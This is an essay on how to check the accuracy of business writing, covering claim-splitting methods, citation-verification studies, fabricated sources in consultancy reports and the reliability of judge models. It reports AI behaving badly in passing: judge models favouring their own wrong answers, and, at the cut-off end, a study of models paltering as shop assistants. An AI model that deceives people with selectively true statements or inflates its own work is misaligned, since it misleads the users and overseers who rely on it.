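Models are good at splitting simple text into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response it came from. Another 13, or 3.2%, were correct but made no sense without the surrounding text. The responses were biographies and similar entries on science and geography. Business prose contains more conditions and comparisons, so I expect more errors there.

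Splitting a text into separate claims can drop a condition. For example, a careless split can turn "Harrow Freight will open a depot in Lyon if the city approves" into "Harrow Freight will open a depot in Lyon". The grader may then reject a claim that the text never made. *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by storing each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with the qualifying details attached. It tests whether each claim follows from the original text and makes sense on its own, but it uses the results only to compare methods and does not treat them as equal to human labels.

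Splitting a text too finely causes a different problem because it can add useless claims that raise the score. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "2025 is a date", which any grader would mark as supported. Three of the paper's authors judged the quality of split claims on five properties. All three agreed on 74% to 93% of the labels, depending on the property, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.5 to 0.88. So specialists can disagree about whether a text has been split well.

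### A supplied document or the whole web

FActScore (2023) made this kind of scoring popular. It split model-written biographies into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. Biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of plain facts about people who have Wikipedia articles, but few business texts have an equivalent source to check against.

SAFE (2024) replaced the fixed source with a search engine. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a model to split the text into facts, search the web for each one and judge whether the results support it. VeriScore (2024) also searches for evidence, but it is designed for text that mixes checkable and uncheckable content, so it extracts only verifiable claims.

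Several later systems mainly save time. VeriFastScore uses one fairly small model (8 billion parameters) to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact skips some searches when a model is confident about a claim, so it relies on the model's memory for those claims, as a judge without evidence does. For the remaining claims, it reads longer parts of the documents because search snippets often contain too little information.

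Checking a claim against a supplied document shows only whether the two match, which is usually easier to establish than whether the claim is true. A grader with Harrow Freight's accounts can quickly check the company's revenue. But the grader can't tell whether a supplied document is current, which is how Tallyman's old $49 price passed.

Some systems don't even compare the facts. *Conformal Factuality Control* scores each claim by how closely it resembles the documents:

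R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]₊

Here c is the claim, x is the user's question and d is a retrieved document. Sim measures similarity of meaning, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. The system keeps claims that score above a threshold, which it sets using claims a judge model has already labelled. This method takes little compute and should remove claims unrelated to the documents. It is probably much worse at catching wrong numbers, since "revenue was $84 million" and "revenue was $48 million" both closely resemble a page of accounts that discusses revenue.

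A web search can find newer information than the supplied document, but it can also return weak sources. Huang and colleagues also point out that a source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Private facts are harder to check this way. Harrow Freight's complaint records aren't online, so a web search can't settle whether complaints fell by a fifth. A grader who counts every unverified claim as false will mark down business text for containing internal information, even though sharing that information is often the reason for writing the text.

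### How reliable the checkers are

People need a lot of help with checking claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each expert proposed six questions in fields where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden tests with known answers, and the experts knew they had to pass such tests to be paid in full.

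The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of these claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored 80%. Given that ratio, the experts missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

The researchers then required a model that disagreed with the existing label to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether its case was stronger than the reason already on file. Over four rounds, with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. It's hard to say how much of this came from the new procedure and how much from the better models. Still, a company will probably catch more errors by having an expert review specific objections, with the evidence attached, than by asking the expert whether a long report is accurate.

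Huang and colleagues used this process to build a benchmark and tested their own checking system on it. Their system reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, and asks follow-up questions about each one until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, and 14.3 points more accurate than GPTResearcher, a general research agent they adapted for checking. Checking systems also proposed labels for the benchmark, which may have given the new system an advantage. But it did nearly as well as possible on outside datasets, so such an advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

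### Testing citations

A citation adds something to check, because the text now makes a claim about the world and a claim about where the evidence is. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers work for the American firm of PwC, the accounting and consulting network. Their program extracted each cited sentence and opened the link, and a judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts. Results for five of the models were:

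| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would therefore be far too optimistic. These models were current in spring 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

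The researchers call the last column "factual accuracy", which is misleading because it measures whether the cited page supports a claim. The judge gave a 0 whenever the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, so many of the failed claims could be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence containing the model's own reasoning could fail because the cited page didn't include it. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is enough to find common mistakes but leaves an uncertainty of several percentage points in any estimate of its error rate.

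More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) rose from 2 to 150, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. This seems likely, but longer reports may also contain more sentences without their own citation, and the counting rule would then account for some of the drop.

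*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures from an earlier benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The models, questions and counting rules all differed, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The same paper warns that tests of support assume the cited web addresses exist, and puts the share of invented addresses at 3% to 13%. If 10 of 100 citations are invented and 81 of the other 90 support their claims, the support rate is 90% among the pages that open but 81% overall.

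*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds no benchmark that tests the claim, the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source together. A text can fail at any of these points, and some expensive business reports have failed at all of them.

### Faults in real consultancy reports

Most of the known cases come from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations in 2026 that covered reports by EY, KPMG and PwC, three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Because it used an automated search to pick out suspicious reports, the cases can't show how common such faults are.

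But others can easily check many of the findings. The Financial Times verified those about PwC in an article that The Irish Times republished. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Financial Times also verified the errors in KPMG's report.

Searching for each cited source catches those that don't exist. GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in EY Canada's 2025 report on fraud in loyalty programmes referred to nonexistent sources and that four more "may not exist online", according to the business magazine Raconteur. The Indian Express reports that EY withdrew the document and said it had no connection to client work.

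One of the invented sources was a McKinsey report on the economics of loyalty. GPTZero traced the citation to a blog post from six months earlier, which listed the same nonexistent report. A program that searched the web for the title could have found the blog post and concluded that the report was real, so the grader needs to find the document itself.

A fabricated citation can name real researchers, so checking the authors' names isn't enough. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare plan that Deloitte Canada wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The plan credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six people named as her co-authors. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and stood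 by its recommendations.

A dead link doesn't prove that the source never existed. GPTZero labels one of EY's citations "hallucinated" but notes that the article might have been removed. Onweller and colleagues' program also gives a 0 for blocked access, so a real article behind a paywall gets the same score as an invented one.

KPMG's case shows how easily people can misread a count of bad citations. GPTZero found that only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report on customer experience were accurate. This doesn't mean that KPMG cited 40 imaginary sources. GPTZero matched 28 of the others to real sources, though the citations had wrong titles, authors or dates, and found the last 12 too vague to match with confidence. It then judged separately whether the matched sources supported KPMG's claims. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives:

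| Verdict on the citation | Total | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | not judged | not judged | not judged |

A grader who checked only the details of the citations would have approved four whose sources didn't fully support the claim, and rejected six whose sources did. The numbers are small, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, GPTZero gave one source "partial support" because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, which is a complaint about quality rather than support. But the table shows that checking whether a citation is accurate doesn't establish whether its source supports the claim.

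Someone has to read each cited page alongside the claim, because a real page may not contain the evidence. GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East and classed four citations as invented, but far more pointed to real pages that didn't support the text. One report claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC system called Citizen Pulse. The footnotes led to real government websites and a press release, none of which mentioned the system. PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

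To catch a misattributed figure, the grader has to compare what the number counts, where and when, as well as the number itself. Another PwC report put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero found 13 million elsewhere in the agency's data, as the number of electric cars sold in China, so a search for the number alone might have seemed to confirm the claim.

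Accenture made similar errors in a report on AI in African farming, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen* in November 2026. The report placed Ghana 47th in a 2023 index of how ready governments are for AI, but the index ranked it 141st. GPTZero also rejected 15 of the report's 89 sources.

Some wrong figures contradict other parts of the same text, so a grader can catch them without any source. EY's report valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused. Six pages later, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half the points are unused, and those are worth $200 billion, the total must be at least $400 billion. A system that checks each claim separately can miss the contradiction, especially if it finds a source for each version.

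A true claim with a poor source can pass all these checks. PwC Middle East cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers as its source on how JPMorgan automated its review of loan agreements. The programme is real, and the press first reported it in 2017. To catch the fault, a grader has to ask who wrote the page and how they would know. The grader should also check PwC's description of the programme as a success story for "agentic AI", since the programme began years before the current kind of AI agent existed.

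GPTZero says its tool is more than 99% accurate, according to Fortune (2026). The company also says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online. If 10 citations out of 100 were flawed and the tool wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound ones, a rate chosen only for illustration, its precision would be about 52%. Internal company documents would presumably trigger many of the false alarms. GPTZero says a team member checked the EY results by hand.

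The faults don't prove that AI caused them, either. Accenture blames human error, and GPTZero accepts that its analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's role in the KPMG report is also unconfirmed. This hardly matters for grading accuracy, since Ghana's ranking is wrong whether a person or an AI wrote it.

These reports can also mislead later checks. GPTZero shows ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeating false claims from one of the PwC reports. A checker that searches the web could find the same report and label the claims as supported because it carries a well-known firm's name.

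Without relying on GPTZero, an academic and a journalist found errors in Deloitte Australia's review of the country's automated welfare penalties, written for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In an enquiry, the journalist listed two books that their supposed author said didn't exist. The journalist also wrote that Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong title and used it to support design principles, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A grader would have to follow the article's argument to catch this misuse, because a search for shared keywords could easily have suggested that the article supported Deloitte.

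Deloitte paid back just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. This matches the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, which the department demanded back in a letter to Deloitte. Some accounts confuse the refund with the fee, including Raconteur, which gives the refund as A$440,000, roughly the original value of the contract.

According to the same letter, Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. By then it had carried out a full review under its chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the case summary, and said that its findings and recommendations still stood. The department published that corrected version but had to replace it with another four months later, according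 to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

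## Asking a judge model whether a text is accurate

A company can ask a judge model how accurate a text is and get a score within seconds, without searching for evidence and comparing the text against it. Unless the judge can search the web, it can use only the text and what it learned in training.

### What the judge has to work with

That is enough to find some errors. A judge model remembers many facts, and it can compare one part of a text with another, redo calculations and estimate whether a statement is plausible. In a longer version of Harrow Freight's investor update, it could catch some errors and would miss others that look much the same:

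| What the judge uses | An error it can catch | An error it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered facts | The update calls Rotterdam a Belgian port | It gives the wrong street for the new Rotterdam depot |
| Consistency | It reports 60 new drivers on one page and 80 on another | It reports 80 on both pages, and the true number is 60 |
| Arithmetic | It calls a rise from $40 million to $48 million an increase of 25% | It calculates the percentage correctly from wrong figures |
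| Plausibility | It claims a profit margin of 70% for a haulage firm | It claims 7%, and the true margin is 4% |

All four checks miss the update's actual error, a revenue of $84 million instead of $48 million. Harrow Freight's accounts probably weren't in the judge's training data. The update gives the revenue only once and calculates nothing from it, and $84 million is an ordinary revenue for a haulage firm. A score of 9 out of 10 for accuracy would mostly mean that the judge found nothing wrong.

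A judge model's memory can make its scores less accurate when a text concerns recent events. A judge that learned Tallyman's old price in training would mark the $49 in the email as correct, and it might lower the score of a corrected email that lists $59.

Recent models can't work out much about new facts, either. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) sets its date threshold at 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models it tests. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, or 23.3%. This measures how well the model answers questions, not how well it judges claims, but a judge that doesn't know the answer has little to compare a claim with.

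### How many false facts a judge catches from memory

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested memory separately from the other abilities. The study started with 26,803 sentences that state simple facts. For each one, a model wrote a true paraphrase and then a false version with one key phrase changed. For example, one false version said that the musician Paul Mounsey came from Ireland instead of Scotland. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.

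When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, it caught 23.3% of the false sentences. When it first broke each sentence into parts and wrote out relevant information about each part, it caught 58.4%. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost the same (21.9% and 58.2%), while Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose from 52.4% to 68.5%. A judge that returns only a score may therefore miss errors that it could catch if it wrote out this analysis first.

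Reasoning also increased GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true sentences when it answered immediately and 10.4% when it reasoned first. Half the sentences in this test were false, so the false alarms didn't matter much. In a report where 50 of 1,000 claims were false, the rates with reasoning would produce about 29 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so fewer than one in four flags would be right.

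Recall varied widely by topic. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues also sorted the facts into 20 groups by how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the things they mention. Recall tended to be higher for the more popular groups (correlation 0.57). The high recall for companies therefore probably depends on how famous they are, and nobody should expect it for Harrow Freight.

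The models made these errors on instruction, by changing one phrase. To see whether a model might make the same errors without being told to, the researchers hid the changed phrase and had the model fill the gap. It produced the same false phrase 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.775% by chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the false sentences resemble real hallucinations, but it's weak evidence, and real errors could be easier or harder to catch than these.

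### Judges on business and finance questions

Answering a business question, such as one about a lease or a valuation, takes correct reasoning as well as remembered facts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench). Financial professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations from scratch, 160 questions in all, and spent about an hour on each question and its reference answer.

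In one accounting question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 after each year of the lease. The model must show the effect on her 2023 accounts. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so she must record the other $4,875 as owed. An answer that gave the expense as $3,000 would read just as smoothly, and a judge model that would make the same mistake is unlikely to detect it.

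Six models answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues used. This gave 1,200 responses, 960 of them to BFF-Bench. Three people marked each response, and for BFF-Bench they were the same financial professionals. They had the reference answers, could look things up but not use a chatbot, and marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. All three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the responses. Dropping the 14% with no clear majority verdict left 1,036.

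Five of the six models then acted as judges and marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers ran each judge five times and used the majority verdict. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts, where 0 is no better than chance. It separates the questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong:

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert reference, judge had been right | Expert reference, judge had been wrong |
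|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The margins of error range from 0.05 to 0.14. Without a reference, four of the judges agreed with the experts much better on questions they could answer themselves than on the others, where they did little better than chance. Yi agreed poorly with the experts on both kinds of question.

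This gap mostly disappeared when the judges received the expert's answer. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.16 to 0.81, although it was marking the same responses. So the responses weren't especially hard to mark for a judge that had the answer. This result counts against two other possible explanations for the gap, which are that the questions a judge gets wrong are presumably harder in general and that kappa depends on how many of the responses are faulty.

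GPT-4o did best of the six models on BFF-Bench, answering 68.1% of the questions correctly, so it was unreliable as an unaided judge on almost a third of them. Llama 3.3 70B got more than half wrong. A company can't tell which questions its judge would fail unless someone already knows the answers.

The judges did better when they compared one correct response with one incorrect response. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on the questions it could answer and 0.30 on the rest. But a company checking an email before sending it rarely has a correct version to compare it with.

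### Good and bad references

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference. Across all five judges, on the questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, after people had confirmed that it was correct | 0.61 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| The expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

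A confirmed answer from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as an expert's, and the difference is within the margins of error. A company can therefore have a model draft the references, as long as an expert checks them. The check matters because the researchers found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions.

An irrelevant reference made little difference, but a slightly wrong one was much worse than none. Slightly wrong references mostly led the judges to reject correct responses, though occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

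In a company, a wrong reference could easily have the opposite effect. The edited references in this study would share an error with a response only by coincidence. But when the writer and the grader work from the same faulty document, as with Tallyman's old price list, the grader accepts the error. Krumdick and colleagues did not test this, though it is probably common, since companies tend to give the writer and the grader the same documents.

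Having the judge write its own reference doesn't solve the problem. In the comparisons between two responses, a self-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. On average, the judges were also more likely to approve their own wrong responses than those of other models, especially when they used their own reference or none. This is a good reason not to use one model as both writer and judge.

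The small Qwen 2.5 7B graded more reliably with an expert's reference than GPT-4o did without one. Some companies will therefore gain more accuracy by spending money on checked references than on a stronger judge.

A judge model that has the correct answers makes almost no mistakes when grading short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human annotator 98.0% of the time on questions with one answer and 99.3% on questions with several. The judge only had to decide whether two short answers matched, so these figures are very weak evidence of how well a judge would grade a ten-page report.

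### Longer texts

Judge models agree less with people as texts become longer and more technical. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compared human scores with those from five 2024 models that scored texts using criteria written by people. The correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and for responses to instructions, about 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries.

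Siro and colleagues conclude that models judge clarity, fluency and engagement well but struggle with factual criteria. Difficulty with facts can't fully explain why models' marks differ from human marks, though, because the two also diverged on the coherence of summaries. Judging a summary's coherence requires following the structure of a whole document, which may be difficult in itself.

A Polish exam shows how far a judge can go wrong even when it has the answers. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts in Poland, and its entrance exam includes writing a legal judgment on a case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models write this part of the 2025 exam. The official examiners marked the results. GPT-4o marked them too, using the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case. In each cell below, the examiners'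 mark comes first and GPT-4o's second:

| Model that wrote the judgment | Use of legal provisions (of 30) | Analysis of the facts (of 30) | Style and language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three texts, but the examiners would have disqualified them for fundamental errors. The models cited articles that don't exist or don't apply, and Bielik, a Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. A careful reader can find that error by comparing two dates, yet GPT-4o gave the text 85. On style and language, GPT-4o's marks for the two stronger texts were only one point above the examiners'.

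The sample is only three texts from one exam, and the judge, GPT-4o, is now an old model. The examiners also knew that models had written the texts, which may have made them stricter, though they said it made no difference because the texts were so far below human work. Strictness alone could hardly explain gaps of 51, 60 and 77 points.

The Polish answer key probably helped the judge less than the references in BFF-Bench did, because it couldn't list every irrelevant legal article that a model might cite. It gave the right conclusions on points such as the deadline, the fee and the outcome, but GPT-4o had to recognise irrelevant articles from its own knowledge of Polish law. In BFF-Bench, the judge can check an answer about Abigail's lease by looking for the same figure in the reference.

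A reference answer can also be turned into a checklist. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) does this for BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business school cases. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given the instructor's solution and a list of points taken from it, and decides whether the answer being scored satisfies each point, so it doesn't have to solve the case itself.

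The evidence that these marks match human ones is limited. Three annotators who had graded at business schools marked the same ten answers, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini regrade three models' answers to all 615 questions. The three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings on individual questions were identical only 35% of the time. Averages over hundreds of questions can evidently be stable when single marks are not, and a company deciding whether to send one report has only a single mark to go on.

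As Patel and colleagues point out, a judge scoring against a checklist also doesn't check the rest of the answer for false or unsupported statements. A sales email could satisfy every point on a checklist and still include Tom Beck's invented quotation.

### Plausible text and true text

A judge with neither a reference nor the relevant knowledge may have little except plausibility to judge by. Judging by plausibility can let misleading text through, as *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows. Four models wrote misleading stories about recent events, and GPT-4o-mini rated how credible each one seemed and whether it was shareable. It accepted 8,201 of 10,794 stories.

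Two annotators checked 150 of the accepted stories and found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. They often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, so those two counts are rough. The audit shows that a high credibility rating indicates that a text sounds right, and that about a fifth of such texts can contain claims nobody can confirm. It doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini favors falsehoods, since the generators had evidently produced few clear ones.

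The researchers then generated 980 false notices that ask the reader to do something. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% to 88% of those on logistics topics, such as a changed schedule or location. It accepted none of the 400 on consumer finance and only one of the 400 on disaster relief. This is probably because many of the rejected notices looked like familiar scams, while a false change of location looks like any other office email. GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions, which asked about credibility, so it would be a mistake to treat such ratings as a measure of accuracy.

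A claim's plausibility is some evidence of its truth. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o-mini rated 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false at 2.77 on average, and 466 credible news items at 5.20. All dated from September 2024 or later, so the events probably weren't in the model's training data. The difference stayed the same when the researchers removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians. But claims that attract fact-checkers are often more sensational than an error such as a wrong revenue figure in an investor update.

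### Style, confidence and cited authority

A judge can rate the same fact differently in different texts because plausibility depends partly on wording. When Kanaan and colleagues added typical signs of a scam to notices, models rated them less credible, even though the claims and requests stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini also accepted 90% of texts written as third-person reports but only 45% of those written as instructions to the reader, with the topic and event held constant. A judge might therefore be more likely to accept a false revenue figure in a news-style update than in an email urging investors to act.

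Reviewing earlier research, Krumdick and colleagues report that the length, tone and order of responses sway judge models. They also cite a finding that these models often ignore correctness when they mark overall quality. The Polish exam offers weak support for this. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the longest judgment, at over 3,500 words, and GPT-4o gave it the highest mark. The examiners ranked it second and found it full of contradictions.

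Much less is known about how a confident tone or cited authority affects a judge model's scores. None of these experiments held the facts constant while changing how certain the writer sounded or adding a respected source. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions to texts that got zero from the examiners. False citations clearly didn't prevent high marks, but without versions of the same texts that had no citations, we can't tell whether they raised the marks.

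A company can easily measure this on its own judge by submitting the Tallyman email several times in each of three versions, with the $49 stated flatly, with "probably" before it, and with "according to our auditors" after it. The price is equally false in all three, so any consistent difference in the accuracy marks comes from the wording. The "probably" version is arguably a little more accurate, so a slightly higher mark for it would be reasonable.

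### Judges from 2026

Most of these judges date from 2024, and newer models are much more knowledgeable. On BusinessCaseBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, while GPT-5.4, released about two years later, scored 87.2%. If models are good at judging answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves, a current model should be a much better unaided judge of textbook finance than GPT-4o was. This is an inference, because the benchmark tested these models as writers rather than judges.

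The most direct recent measurement comes from *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of how well models answer people's requests for information. Two of its authors labelled 222 answers by hand, and GPT-5.4-mini reproduced their labels with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75, so it missed a quarter of what they had marked. These figures would probably be somewhat lower on new answers, because the researchers refined the rubrics to improve the judges' performance and picked the judge that did best on this sample.

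More knowledge helps a judge model mainly with things that people have written about publicly. On the finance questions in BusinessCaseBench, three 2026 entrants, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, averaged 85.9% for real firms and 70.9% for fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the real firms' filings and press coverage in training. A judge model knows little more about a private company like Harrow Freight than about a fictional one.

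Search can supply recent public facts, such as Tallyman's new price if the company has put it on its website. It is unclear how much this improves a judge, because tests in which a 2026 frontier model marks the same texts with and without search are hard to find. A model with access to search may also use it poorly. *Retrieved but Not Read* investigates why models fail to use evidence available to them, and tracks how often they rely on the short previews in search results without opening a page.

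*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that searches the web only when it is uncertain. The judge first marks the answer from memory, and if it is confident, that verdict stands. Otherwise it searches and marks the answer again, and if it still can't decide, it gives no verdict. This saves searches and avoids forcing a verdict, but it depends on the judge being uncertain when its memory is wrong or incomplete. A judge that is confident the price is $49 would not look up the new price. Harrow Freight's revenue isn't online, so the best result is no verdict until somebody gives the judge the accounts.

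## Text whose statements are true but which misleads

A judge model that has Harrow Freight's accounts can catch a wrong revenue figure. But a writer can also mislead investors by taking only the flattering figures from those accounts, and a judge that checks each figure will find nothing wrong. Here is an advertisement for an invented investment fund, aimed at people close to retirement:

> The Corran Fund has grown by 10% in each of the last three years. £10,000 invested at the start of 2023 was worth £13,310 at the end of 2025. The fund holds shares in 140 companies, and you pay no entry fee.

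Every statement in the advertisement is true, but a 60-year-old who reads it will probably conclude that the fund grows steadily and that savings are fairly safe in it. The advertisement leaves out that the fund lost 40% in 2022, and a reader who knew this would hardly call the fund safe. Someone who invested £10,000 one year earlier, at the start of 2022, had £6,000 left by December and still had only £7,986 at the end of 2025.

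The advertisement passes claim checking. It contains four checkable claims (the yearly growth, the £13,310, the 140 companies and the absence of a fee), and the fund's records support all four, so its support score is 4/4. Better evidence wouldn't lower the score, because a grader who opens the table of yearly returns to confirm the 10% will see the 2022 loss one row away but will have no claim about 2022 to check against it.

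### How true statements create a false belief

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, offers a definition that covers this case. A message misleads to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence warrants, whether or not its statements are literally true. Yi applied the definition to 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined, mostly from politicians and social media, and assigned 2,052 of them to one of six mechanisms. The fund examples in the table are invented:

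| Mechanism | Share of messages | How it could appear in a fund advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | "Maria Ode became manager in 2023, and the fund has grown every year since" |
| Exaggeration or quantitative distortion | 22.8% | A chart whose scale starts at £9,500 makes modest growth look steep |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | The text leaves out the 2022 loss |
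| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | The text reports a return that the fund never earned |
| Miscontextualisation | 11.2% | The text displays a genuine award but not its date, 2009 |
| Misattribution | 7.5% | The text credits a newspaper with praise that the fund's manager wrote |

Fabrication and misattribution require a false claim. The other four mechanisms can work with only true statements, although many of the exaggerations in Yi's collection presumably contain false numbers. The shares are based on messages that fact-checkers chose to investigate, so they are a poor guide to how business text misleads.

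The sentence about Maria Ode is true but encourages readers to credit her with the growth. If the whole market rose by 15% a year over the same period, her fund did worse than average, because £10,000 in an ordinary index fund would have become £15,209. Similarly, in one of Yi's real examples, a post gave accurate figures for American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden but paid too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. This encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it.

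Choosing a baseline is a kind of omission. Starting the Corran figures in 2023 makes a loss of a fifth look like a gain of a third. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of misinformation in news, lists the exclusion of comparative data as one of eight types of omission. It also found that genuine news leaves out complexity more often than misinformation does. All writers leave things out, so a grader who penalised every omission would reject much sound text. An omission matters when the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion.

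A text can also mislead by including the damaging fact but giving it very little emphasis. The advertisement could mention the 2022 loss in a footnote, or call it "a challenging year".

### True answers meant to deceive

Suppose a client asks whether the Corran Fund has ever lost a lot of money, and the salesperson replies that it has grown by 10% in each of the last three years. This is paltering, the use of true statements to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models palter when acting as shop assistants. The assistant knew the details of three products, but the customer saw only their prices.

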